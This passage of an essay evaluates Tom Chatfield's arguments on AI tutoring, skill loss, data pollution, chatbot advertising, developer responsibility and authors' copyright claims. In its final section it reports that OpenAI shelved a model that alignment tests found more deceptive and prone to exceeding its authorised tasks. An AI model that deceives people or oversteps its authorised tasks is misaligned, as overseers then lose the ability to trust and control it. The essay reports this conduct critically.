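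| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Direct answers, unless the instructor changed the setting | Students could open it on the course website | About 15% of students ever used it |

The Maryland result is weak evidence about tutors of either kind, so the table supports Chatfield less than it seems to, even though the tutor that mostly asked questions did best and the one that gave direct answers did worst. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15% of students used the tool. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD. If this came only from the students who used the tutor, their grades must have fallen by an implausibly large 0.29 ÷ 0.15 = 1.9 SD each. Something else probably contributed, such as chance differences between the 30 instructors or changes in how they taught. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor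 set to guide students instead of answering them, so the trial couldn't test the tutor as a scaffold.

The Tennessee trial is more troubling for Chatfield, because the tutor there, Khanmigo, resembles his own in asking questions and withholding answers. Only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions. Philip Oreopoulos and Low note that pupils who comply with a Socratic tutor also give bare answers. One pupil, who had already got the problem wrong, asked for the answer because there was "no point doing it again". Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

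In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded the organisation that makes the tutor, emphasises a larger figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. But that figure covers the whole program, including the practice exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to those from the same exercises without AI.

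The tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both asked questions, so tutoring style doesn't explain why one did better. The lessons around them probably matter more. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals, wrote opening questions and led a class discussion after the pupils had worked in pairs. In Tennessee, it was up to the pupils to ask for help. The comparison is loose, though, because the true effect in Sierra Leone could plausibly be as small as 0.03 SD, and many pupils in the Tennessee comparison group used other maths software. The Sierra Leone trial also doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the new lesson format. Organisation alone can raise scores substantially. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that supervised practice on Khan Academy in India raised maths scores by almost half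 an SD over 31 weeks.

Trials that compare different designs on similar students are more informative about design. In a Turkish trial described in the magazine Tech & Learning, researchers gave some school students a GPT-4 tutor that would hand over answers and others a version that only guided them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students with the first version solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without AI, and the guiding version avoided this harm. This contrast is close to Chatfield's distinction between crutch and scaffold.

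*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Chatfield's mastery gate. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils practised with or without AI help, and with or without a mastery rule based on getting three answers right in a row. The rule made pupils more likely to reach three in a row, but did not by itself improve their scores a week later. Combining the rule with AI help gave the most encouraging results, though these were only marginally significant. So a student can pass a gate without learning much that lasts, as Chatfield's sample dialogues also suggest.

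Other results count against the idea that unguided AI is usually a crutch. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without it, and the advantage persisted a week later. This may be because the AI explained new material to them, whereas in Turkey it could do the students' practice problems for them. Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial at the University of Nottingham in which brief written advice on using ChatGPT for learning made no measurable difference. Chatfield wants universities to teach good habits of AI use, and the Nottingham result suggests that brief written advice isn't enough to do that.

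Design therefore seems to matter, but much of it is the design of the course around the tutor. This supports Chatfield's recommendation that teachers should help design how students use AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) supports it too. Motivation also matters. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, but the researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort. A tutor like Chatfield's may work well for students who make an effort and do little for the rest.

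### Whether every skill is worth keeping

Someone might object that Chatfield worries about losing skills that people no longer need. Few adults do long division by hand, and this doesn't seem to harm them. Chatfield himself counts scientific calculators among the technologies that extended human abilities.

Clark's philosophy makes the objection stronger. In 1998 he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he knows the addresses in it. By the same reasoning, someone who can write a good report only with an LLM might still count as able to write one. But Otto chose what went into his notebook, whereas a company trains the LLM and can change or withdraw it. That is a reason to keep the ability to check the LLM's work, though not necessarily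 the ability to do all of it without the LLM.

Checking work often takes less skill than doing it. A shopper can see that £400 is too much for a bag of apples without knowing long division. Anyone can look up whether the cases cited in a legal document exist. But noticing that the document leaves out the most important case takes knowledge of the law, which lawyers acquire partly by researching and writing such documents themselves. A skill is therefore safer to drop if people who never learned it can still catch the errors that matter. As AI makes fewer errors, more skills will probably meet this condition.

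The white paper gives no general rule for deciding which skills these are. Wonkhe's *Educator expertise is needed to work out how AI can uplift*, a response to it, explains why a rule would be hard to write. Tasks that look administrative may be important for building knowledge of a subject, and only people who know how students learn that subject can tell which tasks these are.

Chatfield has another answer that doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. In Social Science Space's *Tom Chatfield on What Skills We Need in an AI Age* (2026), he says that no AI will ever be able to answer questions such as what you love or what you want to do with your life. He wants education to give people "cognitive sovereignty", which includes the ability to examine their own thoughts, change their minds and decide what they care about. An AI might predict someone's choices well, but the person would still have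 to decide whether to endorse them. This is a good reason to keep teaching people to reflect. It justifies keeping a particular exercise, such as the unaided essay, only if that exercise teaches reflection better than the alternatives, and none of the trials measured that.

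## What AI developers owe to the public and to authors

Teachers can redesign their courses, but AI companies decide how to train chatbots and make money from them. In an interview with Orange, the French telecoms group, Chatfield complains that AI systems and their developers' growth depend on promises that have yet to be kept. The interview is undated, but Orange's summary mentions *Wise Animals*, which came out in 2024, and Chatfield still wonders what "ChatGPT-5" will be like, so it took place before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

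Chatfield doesn't list the promises, but he discusses claims that the next model will change the world, that businesses will inevitably automate their work, and that technology makes the world better. Developers have since delivered much of the ability they promised. GPT-5 didn't change the world, but fourteen months later OpenAI released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Automation has also reached some professions. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) describes a summer 2025 survey in which nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work.

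Promises that AI will improve the world are harder to check than promises about what it can do. On The Examined Life, Chatfield says he believes in progress where someone picks a goal, such as fewer children dying of disease, says what it will cost and defends it to critics. A promise to transform education is too vague to meet that standard, but the trials of AI tutors tested specific versions of it, with mixed results. His complaint now applies more to the promised benefits than to the promised abilities.

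### Polluted data and lost trust

Chatfield told Orange that AI could cause "widespread pollution of data" and damage the "informational commons", the shared information that everyone relies on. The argument is that AI makes text very cheap to produce, so a lot of it ends up online. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in October 2025 that AI had written about half of the new articles in a large sample of web pages. But that share had stopped growing in 2024, and people had written most of the articles that ranked well on Google.

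People then read this text, and developers train later models on it. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, and the next model trains only on 1,000 of those sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and a model trained without the fact can't pass it on. Over several generations, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. Models also became much more reliable on factual questions between late 2025 and late 2026, which suggests that developers have so far coped with synthetic text in their training data.

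In the last step, sources become harder to check. Chatfield says that it is "impossible reliably to detect cheating" with AI, which is too strong. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people who often use LLMs for writing to pick out AI-written articles, and the majority vote of five of them misclassified only one of 300 articles. Most readers have had less practice. Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* is about literary prizes going to apparently AI-generated stories, and a reader who feels sure that a machine wrote a story may still have no proof.

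There is less evidence about trust. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, many novelists warn that trust between writers and readers is fraying, but this is their impression, not a measure of what readers think. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, his interview with xpandinhorizon, Chatfield says that the flood of AI content makes trust in particular people and brands more valuable. If so, readers may stick to names they know, which would hurt new writers most. The novelist Joanne Harris writes in ALCS's *A Brave New World?* that AI fiction has already caused the "virtual erasure" of first-time self-published novelists on some sites, though she gives no figures.

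### Who influences the answer

Chatfield expects LLMs to become a "universal interface" that people ask for a digest instead of going to the original sources. Someone who searches for a hotel and gets ten links can see who published each page and that the pages disagree, but they can't see either if they get a single recommendation. The change has already reached ordinary search. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes how Google is moving from a list of links to an answer it writes itself.

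Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, gives an example of how advertising could shape such answers. A 22-year-old asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview, and it starts with advice about clothes. That may be good advice, or the company may have steered the conversation that way because fashion retailers spend more on adverts than career counsellors do. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that a chatbot can influence people more than a search page can, because it responds to each person's questions and concerns.

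OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, logged-in US adults on the free and cheapest paid plans saw them first, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed after 26 March. OpenAI labels the adverts, separates them from the answer and says they do not influence it. People on the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

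These rules deal with the most obvious problem by letting users see what is an advert, but they don't let outsiders check that the answers are independent. Researchers could ask the same questions before and after a hotel chain starts advertising and count how often ChatGPT recommends it. Barcay's example would be harder to detect, because if a company trained one model to favour profitable subjects and used it on every plan, comparing free and paid answers wouldn't show the bias.

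Owners can also influence answers without advertising. In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users the answer that more political violence had come from the right than the left since 2016. Big Issue, a British magazine, reported that Musk threatened to retrain it. Chatfield advises asking about incentives, and he doubts that a Chinese model will be reliable on Taiwan. Users can follow that advice only if companies disclose who pays them and what answers they train their models to give.

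### How inevitability becomes an excuse

Blaming people for a decision assumes that they could have decided otherwise. If AI was always going to develop as it has, a company that trained on books without asking only did what somebody else would have done. On The Examined Life, Chatfield pairs this belief in inevitability with the idea that tools are neutral, which shifts responsibility to the user. A company that holds both beliefs can deny responsibility for making the product and for how customers use it.

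Chatfield uses examples from history to argue that the course of technology is not inevitable. Los Angeles had a good public transit system before the city dug it up to make room for cars. Factories polluted cities and exhausted workers, but over several decades governments passed labour laws and regulated industry. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. These cases show that societies can refuse or reshape a technology, though doing so may be slow or unusually difficult. The factory laws came too late for many workers. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can guard, whereas software is easy to copy.

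He also objects to people who look to technology for transcendence, an escape from ordinary human limits. His main example is the singularity, a predicted point at which AI systems design better AI systems so quickly that people no longer control events. Chatfield calls this a myth, but adds that it "may have a lot of truth in it". He worries about its effect on ethics. Present wrongs can seem trivial to someone who expects technology to bring either paradise or extinction. One such wrong is the treatment of the workers who look at disturbing material all day to keep it out of search results.

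Chatfield accepts that the forecast's likeness to religion doesn't show that it is wrong. People can worry about future systems and still pay attention to present ones. Researchers who fear that a very capable AI might deceive people also test current models for deception, and these tests can protect people who use those models today.

Competition gives developers a better excuse than inevitability. Seen & Unseen, an online magazine, predicts that technology lobbyists will argue "if we don't do this someone else will". That is a critic's paraphrase, but the reasoning behind it is serious. Suppose two companies could each spend three more months testing a model, and both would prefer that both wait. A company that waits alone loses customers to the other, while a company whose rival waits can gain customers by releasing early. Each therefore has a reason to release early whatever the other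 does, even if everyone who works there would like to slow down.

This reply doesn't support determinism, because companies and governments can change the situation together. According to Open Humanities' *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a global slowdown in AI development. The reply is also weaker for decisions that cost a company little whatever its rivals do, such as labelling an advert. It is stronger for publishing a list of training data, which could bring expensive lawsuits that more secretive rivals avoid, but a law requiring every company to publish one would remove that disadvantage.

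### What authors want

Authors are among those with a direct claim on developers. ALCS, which Chatfield chairs, has more than 130,000 members. Its 2023 principles on AI call for choice, recognition, transparency and payment. ALCS then surveyed writers between 27 June and 16 August 2024 and received 13,574 responses. The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns* describes how ALCS presented the results to politicians and about 150 authors that December.

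When asked whether developers had trained AI on their work, 77% of the writers surveyed couldn't say. Only 8% believed that developers had, and of those, 7% (73 people) said that they or their publisher had given permission. Of all respondents, 87% wanted credit and 96% wanted payment even without credit.

| Question to writers | Yes | No | Unsure or "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should developers ask your permission before training on your work? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
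| If ALCS secured payment for training where individual deals weren't viable, would you take part? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| Would you support a licence to use works in prompts? | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Would you support a licence to use works for training? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

In his response to the survey, Chatfield cites the 81% as proof that writers are ready to engage with solutions. He doesn't mention the 48%. The 81% comes from a question based on the premise that ALCS has already secured the money, while the 48% comes from a direct question about a training licence. Supporters of that licence still outnumber opponents by nearly three to one, but many respondents were undecided. Respondents also chose to take part, and most had probably joined ALCS to collect money for their work, so writers in general may care less about payment.

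Some respondents didn't want a licence at any price. One considered the right to refuse more important than payment, and another did not want "to train AI to take my job". But a romance writer who publishes a novel a month to support a family said AI had kept the business going. Publishers Weekly reports that almost all writers who don't use AI worry about training on copyrighted text, compared with 61% of advanced users.

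Under a collective licence, a developer would pay one fee for many authors' works, and ALCS would share it out. ALCS could divide the money by use only if it knew which works the developer had copied, so it also has a practical reason to demand transparency. In September 2026 it announced a payment of £12,427,914 to 31,569 members for existing uses such as photocopying, an average of £394 each. Similar payments from an AI licence would help authors but wouldn't replace the income from a lost career.

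### The case for training without a licence

Developers compare training to reading, and argue that a model mostly learns patterns. Copyright protects an author's wording but not facts, ideas or a general style. One respondent to the ALCS survey agreed that "anyone (or anything)" should be free to read an author's books and learn from them. In the US, developers rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, especially for a new purpose. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup accepted much of this argument in a case against Anthropic. He ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

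OpenAI has also told a House of Lords committee that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. By itself this is a poor reason to pay nothing, since airlines can't fly without fuel and still buy it. A more persuasive argument is that bargaining with each author would cost too much. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 77 million of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, so finding and negotiating with its author may cost more than the book adds to the model's value. But this supports collective licensing rather than free use. *AI Licensing* (2025), by the Copyright Alliance, a US group that represents rights holders, lists existing deals as evidence that a market already works. Deals with large publishers don't solve the problem of licensing millions of anonymous forum posts, though.

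Chatfield writes of the "debts" that governments and technology companies owe to human creativity. Depending on other people's work doesn't always create a debt, and he learned from books whose authors he never paid. But Parliament can decide that a use deserves payment even when readers get it free, and since 1979 British authors have had a right to payment from public funds when libraries lend their books. Paying authors also has a practical purpose, because if AI makes writing so badly paid that fewer people do it, later models will have less new human text to learn from, which is the pollution problem again.

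### UK law in late 2026

UK law normally requires permission to copy a whole book, and its exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a new exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Authors and musicians campaigned against it, and on 18 March 2026 the government announced that this was no longer its preferred option.

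The government has not said what it will do instead. Committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked it which minister was responsible in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter dated 13 October. She also asked about a promised taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, help for collective licensing and a review of how creators can control their work online. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* calls for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In its reply on 27 August, the government offered only to look at best practice on transparency as part of the review of creators' control.

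The courts may not settle the matter soon either. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, and mostly lost in the High Court in 2025. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it doesn't store the photographs. Getty's appeal came before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that the ruling will leave other questions open. The case also shows the limits of a purely British rule, since a company can train its model abroad and sell it in Britain.

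Australia is considering an opt-out plan like the one Britain dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition to the plan and eight new AI copyright lawsuits in the US that month. British creative organisations have written their own Ethical AI Charter. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) quotes a description of it as a "small step" towards defining responsible AI.

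### Chatfield's rules and a case of restraint

Chatfield told xpandinhorizon that he is no expert on regulation, and he worries that indiscriminate rules would drive innovation elsewhere. He still wants some "no go areas", including constant facial-recognition surveillance in public places and the personalisation of services using people's genetic traits. He also thinks someone who loses a loan or a job because of an AI system should get an explanation and a chance to appeal. A company, in his view, should answer for what its system does and not be able to blame the algorithm or a junior employee who had little control over it.

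Chatfield's proposals lack the detail a law would need. He doesn't say who would enforce them, what the penalties would be or how detailed an explanation has to be. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that "your overall profile" was the reason, which would technically explain the decision but give the applicant nothing to challenge. On authors' rights, he supports payment and transparency in his response to the ALCS survey, but he doesn't set a price or say whether a licence should include authors who haven't replied.

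His preference for rules tied to "real effects in the world" leaves another gap, as a decision by OpenAI shows. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The public had not yet used the model, so a rule that holds companies to account for harm already done would not have required OpenAI to stop, though a duty to test models before release might have.

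The decision supports Chatfield's view that developers have choices, even in a competitive market. OpenAI gave up fairly little, though, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company had also set the standard, run the tests and made the decision itself, so the public had to rely on its willingness to enforce its own rules.
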